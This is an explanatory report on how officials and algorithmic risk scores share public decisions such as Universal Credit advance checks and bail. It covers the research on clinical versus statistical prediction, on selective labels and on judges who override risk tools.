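# Human judgement and algorithms in public decisions: when combining them works better than automating

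## How officials, algorithms and communities share a decision

Public bodies use algorithms to help decide who goes free before trial, which reports of child neglect to investigate, which benefit claims and tax returns to check, and where to send inspectors. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into an output. Here the output is often a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of an outcome such as a missed court date or a fraudulent claim. A clerk could add up some scores on paper from the answers to a list of questions. Others come from machine learning, in which a computer uses past cases to work out how much weight to give each fact.

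Often an official reads an algorithm's score and then makes the decision, sometimes with input from the people affected or their neighbours. Sociotechnical integration means designing the algorithm, the staff's work, the rules and the input of affected people as one decision process, rather than installing a model and leaving the office to adapt. An accurate score can still lead to bad decisions if the person who receives it has no time to check it or no authority to disagree with it.

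### One benefit claim, five arrangements

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who cannot cover their bills while they wait for their first payment can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, uses software called the *Universal Credit Advances Model* to assess the risk of each request before payment. In the model's public record, officials describe it as a supervised machine-learning classifier, meaning a program that has learned from labelled past cases how to sort new ones. In its fairness assessment of the model, DWP counted 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each.

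Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains that each claimant gets a risk score and DWP staff review the requests that score above a threshold, the point at which a case starts to be treated differently. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces a scale simple enough to follow by hand, which Kentucky's courts applied to defendants awaiting trial between March 2011 and July 2013. Twelve questions yielded between 0 and 24 points, including seven for a new charge while an earlier case was pending and two for lacking a verified local address and a year's residence in the area. A total of 14 or more put the defendant in the high-risk band. Judges saw only the band, so on this measure a defendant with 13 points looked the same as one with 6 but different from one with 14.

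Any threshold will misclassify some cases. A false positive is acting on a case that did not warrant it, here stopping an honest claimant's advance. A false negative is failing to act on a case that did, here paying a fraudster. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but stops more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. Choosing a threshold therefore requires a judgement about how much worse one error is than the other, which cannot be derived from statistics.

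Suppose an honest woman moves into a hostel, claims Universal Credit and asks for an advance. Fraudsters have used the hostel's address before, and her score is above the threshold. (The detail about the address is invented because DWP keeps parts of its model classified.) Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis whose work McKay describes, places decision systems on a four-step spectrum, from officials with no algorithm to rules that determine the outcome. All four could be used in this case, and a fifth arrangement brings in people from outside the office.

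In the oldest arrangement, a caseworker decides alone whether to pay a claim, using the form and whatever the claimant tells her on the phone. If several claimants share an address that she knows is a hostel, she will not find it suspicious. But she cannot see a pattern across thousands of claims in other offices, so she may well miss a fraud ring working from the same building. A supervisor who rereads her files can correct her mistakes. The claimant can also challenge a refusal, though nobody is likely to challenge a payment.

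If the same caseworker receives the score as advice rather than as an instruction, she can weigh it, and the pattern across offices it draws on, against any private information she has. Private information means facts about a case that the official can see and the algorithm cannot. For example, one call to the hostel would confirm that the woman lives there. Because the caseworker still makes the decision, she can correct the algorithm's error before it harms anyone. But she may also show automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. She would be doing this if she refused the advance because the score was high, even though the hostel's letter was in the file.

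DWP's practice is close to this second arrangement. According to UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, a caseworker manually reviews the claims that the model flags, and DWP makes no automated decisions. UKAuthority drew on a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government departments. Under this design, the caseworker can clear an honest claimant whom the model has flagged, but she can do little about the model's false negatives, because fraudulent requests that score below the threshold never reach her by this route.

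A recommendation adds an action to the score, in this case withholding the advance. The caseworker sees the same information as before and still makes the final decision, but paying the advance would now be an override, a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. She may have to give a written reason or get a manager's approval. If the claim later turns out to be fraudulent, the record will show that she went against the recommendation.

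Adding a recommendation to a risk assessment can change decisions considerably. Kentucky's judges already had risk assessments when the state legislature recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants in June 2011. In the months before the law, 90 per cent of cases fell into those bands, yet judges granted release without money bail in only 32 per cent of them. Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions rose by 50 per cent for those just below it and did not change for those just above, although the risk assessment was the same as before. She infers that judges felt safer being lenient once the legislature shared the blame for a bad outcome. The comparison is good evidence that the recommendation changed judges' decisions, but weaker evidence of why, because nobody observed their motives.

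In an automated decision, the outcome takes effect before a person examines the case. Software refuses the advance and sends the woman a notice, and any correction has to start with her. She must understand the notice, find the appeal route, guess that the address caused the refusal and wait for an answer during the weeks the advance was meant to cover. The official who hears the appeal can correct the decision, but only for people who appeal. Automation is attractive because it is fast and consistent. Claimants with low scores get their money at once, and two people with identical records get identical treatment.

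Community validation means that residents, neighbours or affected people check, correct or rank what an algorithm proposes. It is more common in anti-poverty programmes, where residents help judge which households are poorest. For the advance, DWP might show the woman the facts behind the flag and ask the hostel's manager or a local advice group to confirm them before an official decided. These people see part of what the model produced and know things that no file contains, so they can correct a mistake early. But the woman may not want her neighbours to learn that she has claimed a benefit, still less that a computer has marked her as a possible fraudster, and people who know her may have reasons to favour or harm her.

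Each of these corrections concerns a single claim. If the model makes the same error for thousands of people, a caseworker who sees them one at a time may never notice, so somebody has to examine the model itself. DWP runs a fairness analysis every week, according to UKAuthority. External scrutiny has been more limited. After queries about whether nationality or ethnic origin counted as risk factors, DWP showed classified material to the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain. IMA (2026) said it was assured that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor, but it could not publish the details behind that assurance. Claimants therefore have to trust the watchdog, which itself relied partly on the department's word.

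### What sets public decisions apart

Banks and insurers also score people, and some of what holds for them holds for a benefit office. But a person turned down by one lender can try another, while the woman in the hostel cannot take her claim to a rival department, and a defendant does not choose the court. A private firm also loses business when it wrongly turns away good customers. A public body does not, so the pressure to correct its mistakes has to come from appeals, courts, auditors and elections rather than competition.

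Public bodies also generally owe people reasons they can respond to. Telling someone that their score was above a threshold gives them nothing specific to answer. If they are told "We could not confirm that you live at this address", they can send a letter as proof. Fraud control limits how much an agency can explain, since a full account of what raises a score would help people committing fraud avoid detection. Some legal systems also require human review.

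The aims themselves are in dispute. DWP has to keep money from fraudsters and get it quickly to people who have none, but a fraud score covers only the first aim. Bail raises the same problem. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges, and a judge set bail at $7,500. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A score for the risk of misconduct before trial does not measure how those days harmed him. Two judges could agree exactly on his risk and still disagree about whether to hold him, and better prediction would not settle their disagreement.

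It is also hard to find out who was right. McKay points out that a decision-maker's mistakes show up only after a lenient choice, when the released defendant fails to appear or the borrower defaults. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and it gives a cautious official a reason to be harsh, since nobody can detect the harsh mistakes.

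DWP's figures have a similar problem. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to MPs in which the department's most senior official said that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. The saving came from about 7,000 high-risk requests that DWP agents had rejected. But a rejection does not prove fraud. If an honest claimant gave up because she could not produce a document in time, her case would count as a saving. DWP also trained the model partly on past fraud referrals, which record suspicions that may or may not have been justified.

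### Clinicians against formulas

Researchers have compared expert judgement with formulas since the 1920s, and the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* began a lasting dispute about the comparison. Meehl separated the facts in a case from the method of combining them. A clinician combines them in her head and a formula combines them by rule, but the formula can include an interviewer's impression as one of its items. Drawing on about 20 studies, he argued that the formula would do at least as well on questions with a short list of possible answers. The earliest study, from Illinois in 1928, covered 3,000 parolees and counted how many of 21 factors were favourable for each man. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that prison psychiatrists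 predicted success on parole slightly better than this tally, predicted failure much worse, and left many cases undecided. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the general result almost follows from how the comparison is set up, because if the future resembles the past and predictions are scored only on average accuracy, the rule that best fits past rates is bound to be hard to beat. Meehl did allow an exception for cases where someone knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In his example, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but anyone who knows he has a broken leg this Friday will predict better than the table. Meehl's condition was that somebody should keep count of how often such exceptions turned out to be right.

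Later reviews mostly supported him. Grove and Meehl describe a meta-analysis that pooled 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. A clear difference meant roughly 60 per cent correct against 50. The eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10 per cent. Recht cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in which 52 per cent of 48 comparisons favoured the formula and 10 per cent the clinician. Much of this evidence is old, and some of it is poor. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of structured risk judgements and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before and 89 per cent had serious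 flaws of method. Many had used court or administrative decisions as a stand-in for expert judgement. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), partly addresses these problems. It pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgement, covering 45,673 judgements about the risk of offending, and found that the tools still predicted better.

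These studies compare a person with a formula, but a caseworker with a score on her screen has both her own judgement and the formula's output. Grove and Meehl dismissed the reply that professionals "use both". If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school must still either admit or reject him. A caseworker must likewise grant or refuse an advance. For a yes-or-no decision in which both errors matter equally, overriding the formula improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, because each wrong one replaces a correct output.

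Officials don't necessarily predict better than a formula because they know more. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the formula's data and further information, yet they seldom outperformed it. The extra information perhaps included some facts that justified overriding the formula and many that only seemed important. The official's advantage can also shrink. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records, so predictions can use material that once needed a human reader. They still can't use what a caseworker learns from an unrecorded phone call to a hostel. The caseworker who makes that call has found a true exception, but another who pays a claimant for sounding honest may feel just as sure. Officials will do better than the score only if they can tell these two kinds of case apart often enough.

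## How to measure whether a human adds value

How often is often enough depends on what the office would otherwise do. It could have the caseworker decide without a score, or it could let the algorithm decide without her. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use a different term for success against each alternative. Augmentation means that the human with the algorithm does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the human with the algorithm does better than whichever of the two is better alone. If H is the official's error rate when she works alone, A is the algorithm's, and C is the error rate when she decides with the algorithm's help, then:

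augmentation = H − C

synergy = min(H, A) − C

Here min(H, A) is the lower of the two error rates, and a positive result means the combination makes fewer errors. Synergy is harder to achieve than augmentation because min(H, A) is never higher than H. A combination can therefore show augmentation and still make more errors than the algorithm alone.

Where the law requires a person to decide, the algorithm can't run alone, so augmentation is the comparison that matters. But if an agency could lawfully automate, augmentation doesn't show that its officials make the decisions more accurate than the algorithm would alone. Their decisions might keep only most of the algorithm's advantage over unaided officials.

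### Choosing a side

Suppose an official and an algorithm each judge the same 1,000 benefit claims as either fraudulent or honest. The official is wrong in 200 cases and the algorithm in 150, and in 50 cases both are wrong. So only the official is wrong in 150 cases, and only the algorithm is wrong in 100. They disagree in these 250 cases, and the algorithm is right in 150 of them, or 60 per cent.

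Now let the official see the algorithm's answer before she decides. When it matches her own she has no reason to change her mind, so the 50 shared errors remain. When it differs she has to choose. If q is the share of disagreements in which she chooses the right side, her error rate is:

C = [50 + 250 × (1 − q)] / 1,000

An official who always defers to the algorithm is right in 60 per cent of their disagreements and has the algorithm's error rate of 15 per cent. If she always ignores it, she is right in 40 per cent and keeps her own error rate of 20 per cent. She beats the algorithm only if she chooses correctly in more than 60 per cent of disagreements. If she chooses correctly in 52 per cent, she gets 120 of the 250 disagreements wrong. Adding the 50 cases that both she and the algorithm get wrong gives 170 errors in 1,000 cases, or 17 per cent. That is three percentage points better than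 her own rate and two points worse than the algorithm's.

An official who settled every disagreement with the score by tossing a coin would do almost as well, with an error rate of 17.5 per cent compared with 20 per cent on her own. She would have shown no skill in telling good advice from bad, because the gain comes from moving some decisions to a more accurate source. An agency that only compares results before and after it introduced a score could easily mistake such a gain for good judgement by its staff.

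The 60 per cent mark is consistent with the rule that overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. The official might reach 52 per cent by overriding the algorithm in 100 of the 250 disagreements and being right in 40. Those 40 overrides each remove an error and the other 60 each add one, so the total number of errors rises from 150 to 170.

How much an official could add also depends on how far her errors overlap with the algorithm's. If she had been wrong in all 150 cases that the algorithm got wrong, they would have disagreed only 50 times, with the algorithm right every time, and no way of choosing between their answers could have beaten the algorithm alone. Overall accuracy does not show this overlap. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) examines it for COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to assess the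 risk of reoffending. Earlier research had found COMPAS and human predictions about equally accurate, but it was unclear whether they were right about the same defendants. To measure the overlap, an office needs a record of what its officials think before they see the score.

Even an official who always chose correctly between her own answer and the algorithm's would still make the 50 shared errors, because neither answer was right in those cases. To correct them, she needs a new fact, such as something she learns from a phone call.

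### Outcomes that nobody observes

All this arithmetic assumes that the right answer is known in every case, but in bail it is known only for the defendants who are released. Say a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails 30. Ten of the 70 miss their court date, so those releases count as false negatives. An algorithm would have released 20 of the 30 jailed defendants, but nobody knows whether those 20 would have come to court. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases, because a person selected them.

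Researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have known something the records don't show. For example, a judge may jail a man because he told the court he was leaving the state, and release others with similar records partly because they said no such thing. If researchers treat him as equally safe, they will overrate an algorithm that would have released him. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies this kind of private information as a further obstacle to comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes another complication, involving bail. A judge often sets an amount rather than ordering detention, and a defendant who can't raise it may stay in jail. Whether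 researchers see his outcome can then depend on his savings as well as on the judge.

Researchers have three main ways round the problem. One is to show judges the algorithm's score only in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show why this works even though no one can observe whether jailed defendants would have appeared in court. For example, judges without scores might release 750 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 150 miss court and 600 appear. Judges with scores might release 720 of another 1,000, of whom 130 miss court and 590 appear. False negatives, the people released who then miss court, fall by 20. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups contain the same number of people who would appear if released, apart from chance differences. Judges with scores released ten fewer of these people, so they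 must have wrongly held ten more. These are false positives, so the scores prevent ten errors on balance.

The method requires knowing only the difference between the two groups in how many people the judges wrongly held, not the number in either group. It also requires that defendants not learn whether the judge saw a score, because knowing could change their behaviour. Judges may apply what they learn from the scores to cases without one, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

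Where no lottery exists, the court's rota may come close to one. If judges take whichever cases arrive on their shift, a strict judge and a lenient judge will see similar defendants. Suppose the strict judge releases 50 out of 100, and five of them miss court. The lenient judge releases 90, so researchers know what happened to many people whom the strict judge would have jailed. They can remove the 40 with the highest risk scores from those 90, as if the algorithm had jailed them, and count how many of the remaining 50 missed court. If three did, compared with the strict judge's five, the algorithm's selection seems better than the strict judge's. But that result partly reflects the lenient judge's decisions, because she had already jailed the ten people who worried her most, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The comparison fails if one judge's shifts bring in more serious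 cases.

Bounds require fewer assumptions but give a range rather than a single figure. They are useful for evaluating an algorithm on its own, since courts rarely let one make the decisions. Imagine that a judge and an algorithm disagree about 260 defendants. The judge released 200 whom the algorithm would have jailed, and 160 of them came to court, so she was right about those 160 and wrong about 40. She jailed the other 60, whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows whether they would have come to court. Even if all 60 would have, the algorithm would have been right about only 100 defendants and the judge about 160. She was therefore more accurate, provided that both kinds of error count equally. If she had jailed 200 such defendants instead of 60, the range would have been too wide to show who was more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine bounds with a lottery, which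 can narrow the range. Researchers who want a single estimate have to assume that the recorded facts capture everything relevant to both the judge's choice and the outcome.

### Comparing at the same rate of intervention

An error rate adds together two kinds of mistake. If 300 of the 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, the official might make her 200 errors by stopping 50 honest claims and paying 150 fraudulent ones. The algorithm might make its 150 errors by stopping 110 honest claims and paying 40 fraudulent ones. It makes fewer errors, but it stops 370 claims while she stops 200. It may be better at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones, or it may only be stopping claims on weaker evidence.

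To find out, the office can raise the algorithm's threshold until it also stops 200 claims. Suppose 170 of these turn out to be fraudulent and 30 honest. The algorithm then wrongly stops 30 people, compared with the official's 50, and misses 130 frauds, compared with her 150, so it is better on both counts. When both stop the same number of claims, stopping one fewer honest claim means stopping one more fraudulent one, so whichever has fewer false positives also has fewer false negatives, by the same number. If fewer than 150 of the algorithm's 200 had been fraudulent, the official would have been better on both counts.

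Bail researchers make similar comparisons because judges differ widely in how many people they release. In *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), some judges released half of their defendants without bail and others more than 90 per cent. A strict judge could have few missed court dates simply because she released few people. Overall, judges released 69 per cent without bail, and 13.3 per cent of defendants missed court. A simple points rule would release an estimated 84 per cent, with 13.6 per cent missing court. Researchers can also hold missed court dates constant and compare how many people are detained. For example, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports an estimate that an algorithm could cut a jail population by 42 per cent without more missed court dates. Both estimates come from simulated decisions, so their accuracy depends on how well the researchers handled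 selective labels.

If the rates of intervention differ, the ranking can depend on how much each error costs. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a simple formula for the total cost:

cost = false negatives + L × false positives

L is the harm of one false positive, measured in false negatives. If L is 1, the official's errors in the fraud example do 200 units of harm, and those of the algorithm at its original threshold do 150. If stopping an honest claim is twice as bad as paying a fraudulent one, L is 2, and her errors do 250 units of harm while the algorithm's do 260. The ranking reverses at an L of about 1.8, with the same predictions. Comparing the two at equal rates removes this dependence on L, though L still matters when the office sets its threshold.

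The choice of target, the outcome that counts as a failure, can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge and an algorithm each jail 100 people. The algorithm's 100 include 60 who would have missed court and five who would have committed a violent crime. The judge's include 45 and 12. The algorithm does better on missed court dates and the judge does better on violence, which the judge may have been trying to prevent all along. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore insist that researchers specify which outcomes matter to the decision before comparing performance. In a bail trial in Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues could rank the judge above the algorithm alone on missed court dates only if they counted one needless demand for cash bail as at least as bad as 1.63 missed dates. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 of a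 crime. Below those values, the bounds were too wide to show which was better.

### What happens in experiments

Experimenters can avoid selective labels by choosing tasks with known answers, and many studies have done this. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the human alone, the AI system alone and the two together. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found, covering 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

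Some of these studies measured accuracy, others error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is calculated by subtracting the comparator's average performance from the combination's and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. A small correction then offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower on average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Because g has no units, converting it into a number of wrongly refused benefits requires knowing the spread of scores in a particular office.

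The combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two:

| Combination compared with | Results included | Hedges' g | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of the two alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two alone | Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two alone | Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
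| Better of the two alone | Human stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two alone | AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task people choose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when she grants or refuses an advance. In a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. About 85 per cent of the effects came from decision tasks, and only 34 effects came from creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a machine can take over. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision before the person picked an answer, much like the official with her 250 disagreements.

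It mattered more whether the human or the AI was more accurate alone. One set of experiments in the review used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI system with the same accuracy, 73 per cent, on different tasks. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, but would have done better to accept its answer every time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help, so the combination beat both the human and the AI alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but the review didn't test it directly. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern could be that people lean towards their own first answer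 whatever the task, which would lose them much more accuracy when the machine is stronger than when they are.

An agency can't assume that its own results will be close to these averages, because nearly 98 per cent of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. The average for augmentation may be too high, since statistical checks suggested that studies were more likely to be published if they found that AI helped people. The checks found no sign of this bias in the synergy results.

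Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images and includes large language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, they pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35). So the move to language models has not removed the shortfall. But only 171 of the effects came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The other 91 per cent could show whether AI helped people, but not whether people with AI did worse than AI alone. When the researchers left out eight unusual experiments, the shortfall shrank to g = −0.20.

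AI agents did most of the work for this second review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. A separate AI model found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers, although it might be prone to some of the same errors as the first model. The results look credible because they resemble those of the earlier review, but they need a larger independent check.

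### From the laboratory to the office

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as usually happens in bail courts and benefit offices. The participants and tasks were less like those in courts and benefit offices. Many participants were students or crowdworkers, who do short online jobs for small payments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) found in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the typical study in that review had one session of about 30 trials and never told participants whether they had been right. An official has years to learn where a score goes wrong, provided her office tells her how her cases turned out.

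Laboratory results may underrate officials because they leave out private information. Someone judging hotel reviews on a screen, for example, can't ring the hotel. But they may also overrate officials because volunteers don't work under office conditions. A volunteer judging 30 cases with nothing at stake doesn't have a queue of claimants, a manager who counts overrides, or the risk of press coverage if a released defendant should have stayed in jail.

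Older studies of simple scores remain relevant wherever courts still use those scores, because a points-based bail score does not become more accurate when language models improve. But if an agency replaces a weak score with a stronger model, officials who improved on the score's results may make the model's results worse. Results from before the change would then be a poor guide to what happens after it.

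An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues mention bail as an area where a few rare mistakes may do far more harm than the rest. An official who adds 20 minor errors in 1,000 cases but prevents one disaster would reduce average accuracy, yet many agencies would still want her. To justify keeping her for that reason, an agency would need evidence that she does prevent disasters, which would take a long time to gather because they are rare.

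## Overriding a risk score: evidence from bail judges

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides what should happen to the defendant until the trial. She can release him on his promise to return, attach conditions such as drug treatment or regular check-ins, demand money as security, or keep him in jail. Many American courts give her an algorithm's risk score. She can make a harsh override, jailing someone the algorithm would release, or a lenient override, releasing someone it would jail.

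Interest in automating this decision grew after Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City's judges with a machine-learning model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on courts and decision aids, reports that letting the model choose whom to release could have cut misconduct before trial by up to 24.7 per cent or the jail population by up to 42 per cent. The judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk, and they were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing a minor charge. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Courthouse News, he examined 758,027 decisions and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. (This figure is a share of judges, although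 the article misreads it as the gain in accuracy from using algorithms.) Replacing judges only where they made such mistakes improved decisions, while the effect of replacing them everywhere depended on the policymaker's aims. Both studies tested how well judges predict, but neither shows what happens when a judge sees a score and overrides it.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides directly, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city had developed its own risk tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and turns them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A 6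 for new arrest triggers a recommendation to detain, and about 16 per cent of cases received one.

By law, the judges could consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, which the study calls misconduct. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report that gave the scores and facts the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or evidence of mental illness. The hearing took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes.

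As in Kentucky, the algorithm's recommendation itself seems to have influenced the judges, because release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. But the judges still overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants. With release rates equal, the misconduct rates can differ only if the judge ranks defendants' risk differently from the algorithm, not because she prefers to jail more people. But the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and no one can observe whether they would have committed misconduct. This is known as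 the selective labels problem, and their method addresses it in three steps.

The researchers first choose a cut-off on the risk score and look only at defendants at or below it. Judges released different shares of these defendants, even though the court's rota assigned them similar people. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share she released and draw a straight line through the 62 points. They extend the line to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if all these defendants had been released. For the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, who made up 84.5 per cent of all cases, the estimated rate was 13.8 per cent.

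Next, they repeat this at other cut-offs, covering release rates from just under 70 per cent to 100 per cent. Joining the results shows the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate in that range, so they can compare it with each judge's:

effect of a judge's overrides = her misconduct rate − the algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Suppose a judge released 84.5 per cent of her defendants, and 16 per cent of those missed court or were arrested again. Her overrides would have raised misconduct by 16 − 13.8 = 2.2 percentage points.

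Finally, they estimate how many judges did better or worse than the algorithm. A judge with only a hundred or so cases may look bad by chance, so instead of just counting judges, they use a statistical model that allows for the noise in each judge's result.

On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did worse than if they had released defendants by lottery. However many people it released, a lottery would produce a misconduct rate of about 14.7 per cent, the estimated average for all defendants. The rate among the people the judges released was 15.9 per cent, which implies that the judges tended to jail the safer defendants.

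The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable than the comparison with a lottery. The 2.4-point average has a standard error (the typical size of chance errors) of 0.5 points. The estimate of 14.7 per cent has a standard error of 1.0 point, almost as large as the gap between it and 15.9, so the share of judges who did worse than a lottery could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all. The share who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from close to zero to a little over 20 per cent. But luck probably doesn't explain all the differences between judges. When Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, the judges who did well in the first half tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

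The main result also held under different assumptions. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and used bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, the figure was 91 per cent. Angelova and colleagues report the same main findings in the version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

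They calculate that automating decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year. They also point out that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and still lower the misconduct rate among those released. The number of incidents would rise, however. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct, which is about 13 of every 100 people arrested. Releasing everyone would raise that number to nearly 15.

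### What the better judges did differently

To look for reasons, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Because individual results were noisy, they put a judge in the weaker group only if, under the model, there was at least a 90 per cent chance that she did worse than the algorithm. Even with this loose definition of "stronger", the stronger judges lowered misconduct by an average of 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the weaker ones raised it by 3.5.

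The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not reliably predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. This may reflect habits of quick decision-making from police work, though the study could not test that.

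Since both groups treated the recorded facts alike, the difference between them probably came from information the algorithm did not have. The researchers tested this by training a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the other information they considered was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made fewer mistakes by applying their own usual approach mechanically.

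Some information in the written reports misled the weaker judges. They were harder than the stronger judges on defendants with no telephone number or an address outside the state, although neither fact helps much in predicting risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or people about whom a pretrial officer had noted a specific danger, and both of these facts predict misconduct. The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over their next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rates barely changed.

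In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race. Finances matter because a judge who ignores them may set bail that someone she meant to release can't afford. The weaker judges were 9.9 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same risk score. The stronger judges were 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision.

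These conditions make it harder to tell whether the stronger judges are better at prediction. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will see less misconduct among the people she releases, even if she is no better than her colleagues at choosing whom to release. The survey is also weak evidence because it was small and asked only about money bail, and because people may not know what influences them.

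### A randomised trial in Dane County

Judges did better in Dane County, Wisconsin, where Ben-Michael and colleagues ran their bail trial. The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known American bail tools. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each on a six-level scale, and to give a yes-or-no warning about new violent crime. A local formula then combines these into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit).

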